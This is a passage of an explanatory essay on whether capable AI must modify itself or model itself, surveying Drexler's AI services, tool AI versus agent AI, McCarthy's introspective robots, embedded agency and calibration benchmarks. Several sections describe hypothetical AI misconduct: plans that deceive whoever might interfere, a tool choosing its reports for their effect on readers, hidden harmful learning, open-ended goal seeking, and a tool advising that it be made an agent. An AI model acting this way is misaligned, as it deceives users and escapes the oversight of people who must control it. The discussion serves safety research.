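So far the loop has only improved translation. It becomes recursive when a researcher service, which looks for better training methods, finds one that works twice as fast. The new method goes into the library, and the developers use it to produce a better builder, since builders are also products of research. The better builder then helps to produce a better researcher. The old builder did its job without altering itself until its developers replaced it.

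*Reframing Superintelligence* gives practical reasons for keeping development separate from use. A self-driving car that modified itself could learn only from its own journeys, whereas a central service can combine data from millions of miles of driving a day and send every car the same upgrade. Developers can also test a fixed version thoroughly before releasing it. The separation is possible because a system can be competent without continuing to learn. Drexler compares such a system to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems.

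He also argues that before a system could improve itself to a dangerous level, it would have to be good at developing AI. Developers could use that skill earlier, in an open research process whose parts they can inspect. Confining it to a single closed agent would take more work and, in his view, gain them nothing.

Progress need not be slow without self-modifying systems. Drexler thought basic AI research could run fast with very little human involvement, because its products, such as a better training algorithm, do not act on the world directly. People would concentrate on describing what they want and judging the results. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent essays, lists among their lessons that recursive improvement looks "much more inevitable" than recursive self-improvement.

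People now often ignore that distinction. *When AI builds itself*, an article from the AI company Anthropic's research institute that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

### Whether training counts as self-modification

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, is a hard case for anyone who wants to prohibit self-modification. It can turn random numbers into a system that writes software by adjusting the network's weights millions of times.

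Yudkowsky allowed that one could describe a network in training as "improving itself", but he did not count this as the kind of self-improvement he wanted to avoid, because it leaves people with an algorithm they still understand. Drexler would not count it either, because the training algorithm belongs to the development process and is not part of the released system. He accepts that "self modification" may be a natural term when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system. A system that kept retraining itself while in use would fit that description. Christiano thinks the label should not decide the matter, because what matters is whether people can control the resulting system.

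Another reader of the Arbital entry raised a case that falls between these views. An agent starts with one set of features, the properties it uses to describe its data, and gradually replaces them with better ones it finds itself. The reader thought such an agent might even reach general intelligence without self-modification in the classic sense. On Drexler's account, the agent modifies itself if it replaces its features during use. For Yudkowsky, the important question is whether its builders can still understand what the new features mean.

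Today's language models only partly meet Yudkowsky's conditions. Their training algorithm is known, but he also relied on representations transparent enough for people to monitor the system's thoughts, and the trained weights do not provide them.

Drexler accepted that the components might stay opaque and proposed controlling them from outside. Developers can limit a component's size, the information it receives, and what it retains between tasks. They can also monitor which services it calls on. A system that organises food production has good reason to consult a service on food delivery, but consulting one on making neurotoxins should set off a warning. This standard is easier to meet than Yudkowsky's, but after enough turns of the loop, the services might produce designs that no person could follow, even though no system had modified itself.

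### Whether separate services can compete with a single system

Drexler's outside controls work best when the services are separate and each has a known job. Ngo argued that this creates a dilemma because services become harder to make safe individually as they get more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single unified agent.

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his criticism of Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the criticism. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might well have parts, but thought a system whose parts people had specified, or could even understand, would lose to one that had learned its own structure. He added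 that if any useful part counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a collection of such services may be as dangerous as any other agent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report, made a related prediction based on the history of machine learning. In image recognition and language processing, engineers used to divide a problem into stages and build each stage separately. Once they had enough data and computing power, they got better results by training one network on the whole task, from raw input to final output. Shah expected services to come first, because they need less data and computing power, and single integrated systems to replace them on one task after another. Developers would still combine services for newer and harder tasks. Where a single system replaced separate services, the controls that depend on their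 separation would stop working.

Drexler answered that a broad range of abilities consists of a great many tasks, not one with a single input and output, and that most of these tasks have little to do with one another. A system for organic chemistry gains almost nothing from a direct link to one for ancient Greek. He thought that the single general agent only seemed simpler because its mechanism was hidden. He also thought that focused components, which developers can reuse in new combinations, would make a system more flexible. Shah suspected that the tasks look separate only because human minds are limited.

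In 2023 Drexler reviewed his model and found that it still fitted the way companies develop AI, although he had not anticipated anything like large language models. He had imagined specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that one general system would be harder to build than many narrow ones, but denied that it was decisive. In his favour, companies were adapting general models to particular tasks, and the most striking use of AI in AI development was having language models generate training data for other language models.

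This evidence favours Shah on whether abilities will end up in one system or many. It favours Drexler on self-modification, because a model can be very general and still keep the same weights from its release until its developers replace it.

However, a system with fixed weights can still learn. Shah pointed out that a trained system with access to external memory can learn and plan while it works. If it had a harmful aim that required knowledge of genetics, it could read textbooks until it was confident of its plan, and its developers might never see a failed attempt. Under Drexler's model, developers can withhold lasting memory from any service that doesn't need it, but this protection lasts only as long as they are willing to do without its benefits.

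Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, wondered whether some kinds of thinking require agency. People decide where to look, which books to read and which part of a problem to tackle first, and a system that does the same might eventually outperform one that doesn't. He also asked about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense. Drexler thought such tasks might need new designs with broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they work, but that these would still be services and need not be agents. Alexander was unsure about this. He thought that if developers produced such common sense by training systems in simulated worlds, agents might be easier to make than services.

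### Whether someone would build the agents anyway

These criticisms are compatible with Drexler's basic claim that AI can speed up AI research without any system modifying itself. A more damaging objection is that people would build self-improving agents anyway because they would be more useful. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a system that studies past methods of making paperclips and proposes plans, which people review and use to make paperclips 10% more effectively. An agent free to devise and carry out its own strategies could do far more, which creates pressure to build one. Alexander reported that Drexler disagreed, but said he could not understand Drexler's reasons.

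Ngo described how the pressure might work inside a company. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It merges its narrow systems into one that decides and acts, and may give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

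Shah expected people to remain involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time, because checking a plan takes little effort when AI has done most of the thinking. Ngo replied that AI would then have the role of today's chief executives, and people would have the role of today's boards of directors.

Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake collections of services once both existed. An agent with an open-ended goal always has a reason to make itself more capable, while services improve only as fast as cautious people direct them to.

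Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked what would stop someone from combining the services into an agent. One service could make long-term plans and another could carry them out, using the internet for anything else they needed. Shah first answered that two limited services would not form a system with dangerous aims of its own. He then conceded that the danger could reappear in the plan, which might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. People could still read the plan before the second service acted on it, but someone racing to get ahead might skip that step.

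Drexler answered the economic objection by arguing that customers pay for results, such as a car driven, a patient treated or a theorem proved. AI services can supply all of these, using stable agents with limited tasks where a job requires action. Military and commercial competition rewards such results and does not inherently require an agent that transforms itself, so he judged the incentive to build one to be remarkably small. For strategic decisions, where speed matters less and the stakes are higher, he expected people to take advice from AI and keep the final say.

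Drexler wrote in his report that general agents will probably appear "unless actively prevented", that advanced services would make them easier to build, and that no clear line separates the safe services from the unsafe agents. He hoped that by the time such agents appeared, people would have AI services that could detect and contain a dangerous one. Dai objected that this plan needs a period in which the services exist and the agents do not, and that there may be no such period if anyone can assemble an agent from services. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that the agents would be harder to build, but agreed that the report's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

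Drexler partly conceded this point in 2023. Because of language models, he now thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would probably develop them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable arrangement of focused ones.

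## The case that competence requires self-knowledge

Byrnes tried to keep self-knowledge out of his oracle, and most of Drexler's services would hardly need it. Other researchers think a system must keep track of what it knows, what it is trying to do and where it tends to go wrong in order to do difficult work in the world. The classic version of this argument comes from John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist often credited with naming the field of artificial intelligence.

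### The introspection a robot needs

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, argued that a robot would have to know "quite a lot" about its own mind to do the jobs people would give it in the everyday world. He called a program conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes, which is self-awareness in the functional sense.

McCarthy's robot stores what it knows as sentences in a logical language. It can reason only with the sentences in a small part of its memory, which counts as conscious. The sentence "the door is open" might enter this part when the robot looks at a door, and "I don't know Ana's phone number" might enter when it inspects its own memory. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) and *Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997) list what such a robot should be able to observe about itself.

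| What the robot observes | What this lets it do |
|---|---|
| Its body, power supply and communication channels | Place its arms correctly and notice a low battery |
| Whether it knows a fact, such as a phone number | Stop searching its memory and look the number up |
| A journal of what it has done and thought | Refer back to past beliefs, observations and actions |
| Its goals | Reason about its goals as well as follow them |
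| Its intentions | Ignore possibilities that its plans make irrelevant |
| How it reached each belief | Revise the belief when the grounds for it change |
| Why it doesn't believe something | Explain the gap to itself or to a user |
| Its whole state of mind up to the present | Step outside its current assumptions and examine them |
| What it can achieve now, and by what actions | Choose between its options |

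Several of these follow because a robot in the everyday world has to act on uncertain beliefs. It might conclude that a shop is open because it is Tuesday morning. If it has recorded that reason and later learns that Tuesday is a public holiday, it can tell which belief to drop.

It is surprisingly hard for a robot of this type to establish that it doesn't know something. To be certain that it doesn't know Ana's number, it would have to show that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. Everything follows from contradictory beliefs, so this would also show that its beliefs are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a logical system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore had the robot conclude only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*,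 proposed a simpler method. The robot runs its ordinary look-up procedure, which does a limited amount of work, and concludes that it doesn't know the number if the procedure fails to find it.

McCarthy did not want robots to copy the rest of the human mind. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces the section of his 1995 paper where he explained why. In people, a chemical mechanism inherited from other animals makes anger bring to mind a class of ideas about its target and ways to attack it. Engineers could imitate this mechanism with a number for the robot's "level of fear", but McCarthy thought a robot should weigh danger against its other goals instead of panicking.

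He also wanted to leave out the human tendency to keep pursuing sub-goals after they stop serving their original purpose. For example, children learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, but can later hold these ideas independently of that aim. He advised against robots that look sad, bored or angry, because people would start to treat them as persons, and "human society is complicated enough already."

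McCarthy argued that human-like emotions do not come automatically with intelligence and that engineers would have to make a special effort to add them. On this view, a robot could know a great deal about itself without fearing for its own survival. But he meant robots whose mental structure people design. A language model learns from text written by people who have these emotions, so it might acquire some of them without any special effort by engineers.

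### A system inside the world it models

McCarthy's list is based on the jobs a robot would do, but a more general argument starts from the fact that any real machine is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces this argument with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it.

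Emmy has to account for her own outputs. Suppose she is mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will read her map and build the road somewhere else, so no map she draws can be right. In milder cases an accurate prediction exists, but she can find it only by allowing for the effect of publishing it.

Like Byrnes's oracle, Emmy cannot contain a perfect model of herself, so she has to represent herself in outline. Since the world includes her, every hypothesis she can hold about it is also at least slightly wrong. Many mathematical guarantees about learning from evidence assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without this assumption, a learner's probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. Emmy therefore has reason to keep some record of how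 far she can trust her own model.

How much this matters depends on the task. A weather forecast has no noticeable effect on the weather, so a forecasting program can leave itself out of its model without losing accuracy. Byrnes's share-price predictor moves the prices it predicts, and it will mispredict them if it ignores that effect.

More self-knowledge can also make a system worse at choosing. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has access to its own source code and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

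A proof of the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" would make the program take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the program would never take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, then one can prove the statement itself. So this statement has a proof, and given enough time to search, the program always takes the $5.

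A program that works with probabilities has a related problem. To calculate what would follow from an action, it divides by the probability that it will take that action. If it predicts with certainty that it won't, that probability is zero and the calculation is undefined. One partial remedy is to make the program occasionally act at random, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience what the alternatives lead to.

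Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real machines to lose money in this way. They use the puzzle to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of how a system should reason about its own choices. A simpler program that treated its choice as open and just compared the two bills would take the $10.

A self-model is more clearly useful when other agents are trying to predict the system. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. It applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will betray. But one that also predicts its own actions, and knows it is playing against an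 exact copy of itself, can reason that the copy will do whatever it does, so either both will cooperate or both will betray. It then cooperates and earns more.

Such games could arise in practice, because a company can run many copies of one model. However, Meulemans and colleagues prove their results for ideal reasoners whose hypotheses include the truth about themselves and everyone else, an assumption they describe as hard to satisfy.

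### What two theorems prove about models

Two mathematical results may seem to prove that competence requires self-knowledge. The older is the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

The theorem is weaker than the title. Among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that this shows only that some good regulators are models, namely those that are not needlessly complex.

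*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the mapping could assign the same action to every state. For example, if the best way to protect a vault is to keep the door locked whoever knocks, a bolt that never moves would count as a model of the visitors. We can also learn little about neural networks from the theorem, because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025).

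Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. Whenever a system regulates something well, an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of an interpretation that the observer can choose not to adopt. Neither the original theorem nor the replacement requires the regulator to model itself, so a thermostat that tracks the room doesn't also need a model of itself.

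The newer theorem, from Richens and colleagues, makes a more substantial claim about a more capable system. Their agent can pursue a large range of goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault. On every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent, so with *δ* = 0.1 its chance is at least 90% of the best agent's. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that every state can be reached from every other.

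The proof shows how to extract a model of the world from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a researcher wants to find out how often a robot's gripper succeeds in picking up a cup.

1. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Over the next 100 attempts, it must either pick up the cup at most 20 times or pick it up more than 20 times.
2. The robot commits itself to one of these with its first action. A competent robot chooses the likelier one.
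3. The researcher repeats the question with 21, 22 and so on. If the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 30, its choices imply that the gripper works about 30% of the time.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state, and *P̂* the estimate from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

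For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be. But an agent that is perfect only at single-step goals need not have learned these probabilities at all.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that see only part of their world and act partly at random.

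This is good evidence that a general agent needs a model of the world, but not that it needs a model of itself. The probabilities describe what happens after each action. They don't include which action the agent will choose, how often it makes mistakes or what sort of machine it is. A self-model follows only where the agent's own condition is part of the world in which it pursues its goals. If a flat battery ends the job, a robot that is good at long jobs must have learned how quickly driving drains the battery, but it may represent the battery as just another object, like a door.

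The recovered model does have a separate place for the agent's actions, which was enough for Byrnes to call a reinforcement learning agent self-aware. By that strict standard, the theorem counts against the possibility of a general agent with no self-awareness. The theorem doesn't apply to Byrnes's oracle, which pursues no goals. Richens and colleagues also caution that they showed only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

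### Knowing when not to answer

The most practical argument for self-knowledge is that a system should be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Suppose an assistant gets 100 legal questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 25% chance on each of the other 40. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two because somebody may act on it, and "I don't know" scores zero.

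| What the assistant does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 64 | 36 | 0 | −8 |
| Declines the 40 it is unsure of | 54 | 6 | 40 | 42 |

The assistant that always answers gets more questions right but does more harm than good. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which here is two thirds. If wrong answers lose no points, always answering scores higher, by 64 points to 54. A developer who scores a model only on correct answers is therefore training it to guess.

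Calibration alone would not help this assistant. If it gave every question a 64% chance, its confidence would match its overall record, but 64% is below two thirds, so it would decline everything and score zero. It also needs enough discrimination to tell the 60 questions from the 40.

*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), introduced a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure how often models guess. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. At its launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Artificial Analysis released a revised version in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers it gives divided by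 the number of questions it does not answer correctly, including those it declines.

The most knowledgeable models guess more often than some less knowledgeable ones. In results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable models were the three most accurate, and the best of them answered 67% of questions correctly. Other models had the three lowest hallucination rates: 1% for the very small MiniCPM5-1B, 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B.

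These results make it hard to argue that models learn when not to answer just by becoming more competent. If they did, the most accurate models should also have the lowest hallucination rates. But hallucination rates measure only behavior, and a model may have an internal signal of uncertainty and still guess because its training rewarded guessing.

A low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. A small model can reach 1% by declining nearly every question that is hard for it, including ones it would have answered correctly.

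### Whether a separate program could do the same job

The legal assistant can get all 42 points without any concept of "me". Suppose engineers keep a log of 10,000 of its past answers, which lawyers have marked right or wrong, and the assistant has no access to this log. A second program learns from the log that the assistant is usually right about contracts and usually wrong about shipping law. The second program then withholds the assistant's answers on shipping law and refers those clients to a lawyer.

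Schubert gives operating systems and thermostats as examples of systems that monitor their own processes without a self-model they could reason with. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, imagined a program that runs a theorem prover, checks its intermediate results, and restarts it if too many are redundant. He also observed that skin gives people a clear boundary between self and non-self, while the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary.

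That observation limits what the second program shows. If the assistant and its monitor count as one system, that system has and uses information about itself. The benefit still comes from self-knowledge, but the knowledge can be in the third person and in a separate component. This helps a design like Byrnes's, because engineers can add a monitor without putting anything about the oracle into the oracle's own world-model.

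A separate monitor works well when the task ends with an answer, new questions resemble old ones, and people have checked enough of the old answers. Translating letters, reading medical scans and answering factual questions can meet these conditions. McCarthy himself came to think that self-awareness was unlikely to be useful in "a program that just computes an answer", and more likely to help programs that carry on an activity over time.

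The monitor helps much less with new kinds of task. If the legal assistant starts designing bridges, its record on contracts is a poor guide to how well it will do, and an engineer would want to know which relevant skills it has.

A confidence score also doesn't identify what a system should change. McCarthy wanted a theorem-proving program to be able to detect that it was progressing slowly because it had proved the same intermediate result many times in different forms. Detecting this would let the program stop repeating itself and finish the proof, whereas a confidence score of 30% might make it give up.

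Some questions are partly about the system itself. In an example from Schubert, someone comes home and asks a household robot whether anyone phoned. The robot has no memory of a call, but it might have been switched off or in the garden when the phone rang. To conclude that nobody phoned, it has to reason that it was on and within earshot the whole time, that it would have heard the phone, and that it remembers such events for several days. A general confidence score doesn't contain these facts.

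A self-model in the third person would be enough here. The robot could store the facts about itself under the name "Robot 7", work out that Robot 7 would have heard a call, and report that there was none. It would still need to link that name to its own memory, because it infers that there was no call from having no memory of one.

The link matters more once the robot has to act. If its journal records that Robot 7 left a pan on a hot stove, a robot without the link could accurately report this to anyone who asked but still not move, like the lost author of the hiker's guide.

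## The case that useful tools are pushed to become self-improving agents

A household robot needs to link its records to its own wheels because people want it to act. If advanced AI only gave advice, much of that need would disappear. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could work this way in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

### A route planner for every problem

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which uses Google Maps as the model for AI on any subject. Karnofsky thought a general AI built like Google Maps would have no reason to trick its user, just as Google Maps has no reason to trick a driver. If the calculation is a separate step in the program, programmers can replace the instruction to act with one to explain the result. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have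 listed its leading answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky therefore thought a tool should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work. He accepted that some routes to general AI, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding it, might rule out a tool. But most of these would also rule out the Singularity Institute's plan to build an agent with carefully designed goals.

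Karnofsky had already heard three objections. Some people expected general AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought the result would have to be an agent. He doubted both claims. He thought programmers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. He also expected that any software able to improve itself this much would already be very useful as a tool.

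Others pointed out that a tool needs data, and that gathering data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can treat its existing data as fixed and report what else people should collect, and why. Once experience showed that some kinds of collection were safe, people could let the tool do them without review.

The remaining objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. Karnofsky replied that such a person, already ignoring ordinary caution, would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

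He concedes something to his critics in his answer about data, because he would let a tool gain autonomy one permission at a time without saying where the permissions should end.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and accepted that it might be the best design, but he denied that it was simple or obviously safe.

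He first objected that a planner can't just score every option. Even a route planner can't check all possible routes, so it needs a search method that rules out most of them, usually by estimating the distance left. Many hard problems have no good estimate of this kind. A computer can work out exactly what any series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but nobody can look at two positions and tell how many turns separate them. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

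Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to beat human solutions would have to do original research and write its own programs. He noted that people solved the cube without modifying themselves, so the example doesn't show that a planner must rewrite itself. But a planner that keeps a program it has written and uses it on later problems has added to its own scaffold, which is a modest form of self-modification.

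The tool's results are also difficult to explain. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a medical tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no doctor could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The builders might respond by scoring the tool on how well people understand its plans, but the tool would then choose its words for their effect on the reader.

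Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will die soon and that nothing can prevent it. In despair, he ends his life. This makes the prediction true and technically meets his request, since the disease is gone at no cost.

This can happen only if the tool selects its reports by what they cause people to do. Google Maps selects a route by its expected travel time and then draws it, without calculating how the drawing will affect the driver. A general tool could also select its answers without calculating how people will react to them, but its builders would have to specify this in the program. In Yudkowsky's view, the instruction to make suggestions and not do anything is "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics.

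Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. People notice the programs that require their input and overlook the far larger amount of code that doesn't. He thought designers usually leave people out because human advice is too burdensome to get or adds too little.

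### The human reviewer as the bottleneck

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who writes under his first name, turned this observation into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people take up a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then becomes

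1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*]

times faster. Consider a ten-hour process in which a machine works for five hours and a person reviews the result for five. Here *h* is 0.5, so even if the machine's part took no time at all, the process would only be twice as fast.

| Time the machine needs | Total with five hours of review | Speed compared with the original | Further gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
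| 5 hours | 10 hours | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 1.7 times | 6 times |
| 6 minutes | 5.1 hours | 2 times (rounded) | 51 times |

The incentive to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the machine improves. Dropping the review makes the process twice as fast at first, but 51 times as fast once the machine needs only six minutes. Gwern's own example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a firm's staff accounted for half the delay, faster programs could never make it more than twice as fast, and its competitors would beat it to every trade.

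Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program suggested moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human player had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The human player's main role now is to prepare opening moves before the game.

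Gwern added that advice is often a substitute for what people want. Drivers consult a route planner because they want to arrive, and many would rather not drive at all. He accepted that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but he expected the pressure toward them to remain. He cited the US military, which had promised to keep a person in control of its armed drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

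Amdahl's law accounts for the time a review takes but not for its value. Suppose one result in 100 contains an error that would take 1,000 hours to repair, and the reviewer always catches it. The review then saves an average of ten hours per result and takes five, so it is worth keeping. If the machine improves until only one result in 1,000 contains such an error, the review saves an average of one hour and still takes five. More reliable machines therefore weaken the case for review, but a large enough loss can justify keeping it even when errors are rare.

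This calculation assumes that the firm pays for its own mistakes. If other people bear most of the damage, the firm may drop a review that is worth keeping for society. A firm can also review only a sample of results, or only the costly decisions.

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument went further than Gwern, saying that people will inevitably build any agent they can, as they built the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, although the idea is well known. The second commenter admitted that such weapons need massive infrastructure and political will, while an agent might need only knowledge once computers are powerful enough.

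The economic argument gives good reason to expect systems that act without approval, but less reason to expect systems that change themselves. An aircraft's autopilot acts without approval but does not change how it flies. Drexler's services can likewise act without approval while their developers make all the changes to them.

### Choosing data, computation and design

Gwern's other argument does apply to self-modification. He claimed that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, because the methods a system uses to learn to act in the world can also improve how it thinks and learns.

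A system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at one of 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows whether a given dose is toxic. A system that learns from tests at random doses may need roughly 1,000 of them to locate the threshold precisely. A system that chooses the doses can test the middle one, discard the half of the range that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. In simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of *ε* falls from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*).

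For some tasks, data may be almost useless to a system that did not help choose it. A collection of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grip, since a grip requires a long series of precise movements. A system that can try its best guess, see what happened and try again can work towards a grip. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

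Gwern found the same advantage at every level of a neural network's operation. The choices differ in what they leave behind.

| What the system chooses | Example | What has changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look and how long to calculate | Spending extra steps on the blurred part of a photograph | Nothing lasting |
| What to learn from | Asking for more pictures of cats after seeing 99 dogs and one cat | The weights, once it trains on the new pictures |
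| How to learn | Setting how far each error should shift the weights | The weights |
| How to build the network | Trying different numbers and types of layers | The design |

A system that chooses its own training data, learning rules or design is modifying itself. For example, a classifier that requests cat pictures and trains on them indirectly changes its own weights. A network that redesigns itself is close to the most extreme form of self-modification.

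But in much of the research on automated design that Gwern cites, one program proposes designs for a different network. The second network benefits without making any of the choices, and its developers can freeze its weights before anyone uses it. This arrangement fits Karnofsky's fixed rounds of improvement and Drexler's development services. Gwern's evidence therefore supports giving AI a large part in developing AI, but a finished product can benefit from that work without continuing to modify itself.

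A product gains more from learning in use when its surroundings differ from anything in its training. For example, a robot in a new factory can learn where the floor is slippery only by driving on it. Gwern also warned that a system trained only on human examples may be unsafe, because people avoid the worst mistakes and their records therefore rarely show those mistakes or how to recover from them.

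Gwern admitted that the extra choices make a system harder to build, can require much more computing power in training, and sometimes increase the amount of data it needs. He called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He claimed only that agents do better in the end, and that their lead probably grows as tasks get harder and computers get faster.

### What the superset proof establishes

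Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool does, since it can choose to take no action except giving its answer. Where other actions would help, it can take them. If *T* is the set of possible tools, *A* is the larger set of possible agents, and *V* measures how well a system performs, then

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

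The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible members of each set. Developers have to find a good member by training with limited data and time, and they may find a better one by searching a smaller set. Gwern himself stated that the argument assumes an agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The definition of *V* also matters. If *V* counts only correct answers, an agent that gets slightly more right ranks above a tool, even if the agent costs ten times as much or occasionally deletes a customer's files. If *V* includes cost and harm, the inequality still holds, because the best agent would refrain from harmful actions. But developers would then have to find an agent that reliably does so, and the proof doesn't help with that.

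Gwern also doubted that developers can prevent a system from becoming an agent by training it only to predict. He had thought the idea that a tool might contain dangerous planning of its own was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but much of that text describes people pursuing goals.

### A tool among its own resources

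In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that even a tool's advice could lead to an agent. He called this a "somewhat weaker argument" that grew out of a conversation with another researcher, Daniel Dewey.

Suppose a company asks a planning tool for the best way to reduce its energy bills. A good plan uses the company's money, staff and equipment as effectively as possible. That equipment includes the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing the company has. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal, and this becomes more likely as the tool becomes more capable.

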